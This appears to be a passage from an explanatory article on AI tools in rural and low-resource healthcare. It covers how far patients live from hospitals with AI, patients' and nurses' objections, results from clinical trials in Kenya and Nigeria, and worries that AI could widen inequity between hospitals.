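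Johnson's distance figures are more useful for patients who can reach only one hospital. About 71% of Americans live within 30 minutes of a hospital with AI, and roughly 100 million live farther away. The worst-served tenth of the population travels about 61 miles to reach one, compared with about 11 miles to any hospital, so most of these people's local hospitals have no AI.

The data come from a 2024 survey, and more hospitals have adopted AI since then, so the distances have probably shrunk. Living near a hospital with AI also doesn't mean the AI helps with diagnosis.

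### What patients and clinicians object to

Some patients don't want AI involved at all. Zionts and Tahir interviewed residents of Hot Springs, South Dakota, a town of about 3,400. One, Tara Haffner, worried about mistakes and wanted her care to stay between her and her doctor. Her concern is less hypothetical now that American officials have proposed using AI to replace staff, not only to help them. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has told senators that AI nurses can provide "concierge care" to rural patients.

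The trials in Kenya and Nigeria don't support such a substitution, since a human examined every patient and AI only commented on the notes. They also don't show that patients accept AI. In Kenya, patients in both groups gave a median satisfaction score of 4, and 95% said the consultation was the right length. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that AI can fit into clinical work without undermining patients' trust or clinicians' autonomy. But patients never saw the tool's screen, so their answers show only that it didn't spoil the visit. Patients who talk to an AI nurse might react very differently.

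Nurses object mainly to losing time and control. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a night shift worked by a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. An alert calls her away from one patient to check on another, and she spends much of the night correcting AI-written summaries. A man with an accent throws a shoe at the screen meant to explain his discharge because the software can't understand him. He doesn't know how to follow up with the specialists he needs, so his care fails at the last step even if his diagnosis is right.

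By contrast, Phillip Mues, who runs technology at a rural hospital in Valentine, Nebraska, told Zionts and Tahir that AI is already saving clinicians time and reducing burnout. Both accounts may be accurate, because a tool that drafts a doctor's notes removes work, while one that raises alerts usually adds some. The added work would be hardest on a hospital with two nurses on a shift.

Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians could also lose skills if they rely on AI for too long. The risk is greater at a small clinic, where an officer may have no colleague to ask when the connection fails. So far the Kenyan officers have relied little on the tool, fully following fewer than one in five of its most serious alerts.

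Amirfar (2026), a doctor at an American community hospital, worries in *I Hope You Are Doing Well* that tools meant to spread medical knowledge may widen the divide between wealthy health systems and safety-net hospitals, depending on how governments and hospitals manage their adoption. The trials partly support his worry. Deaths fell most at hospitals with electronic records and staff who could respond, while clinics with fewer resources to respond saw smaller benefits or none.
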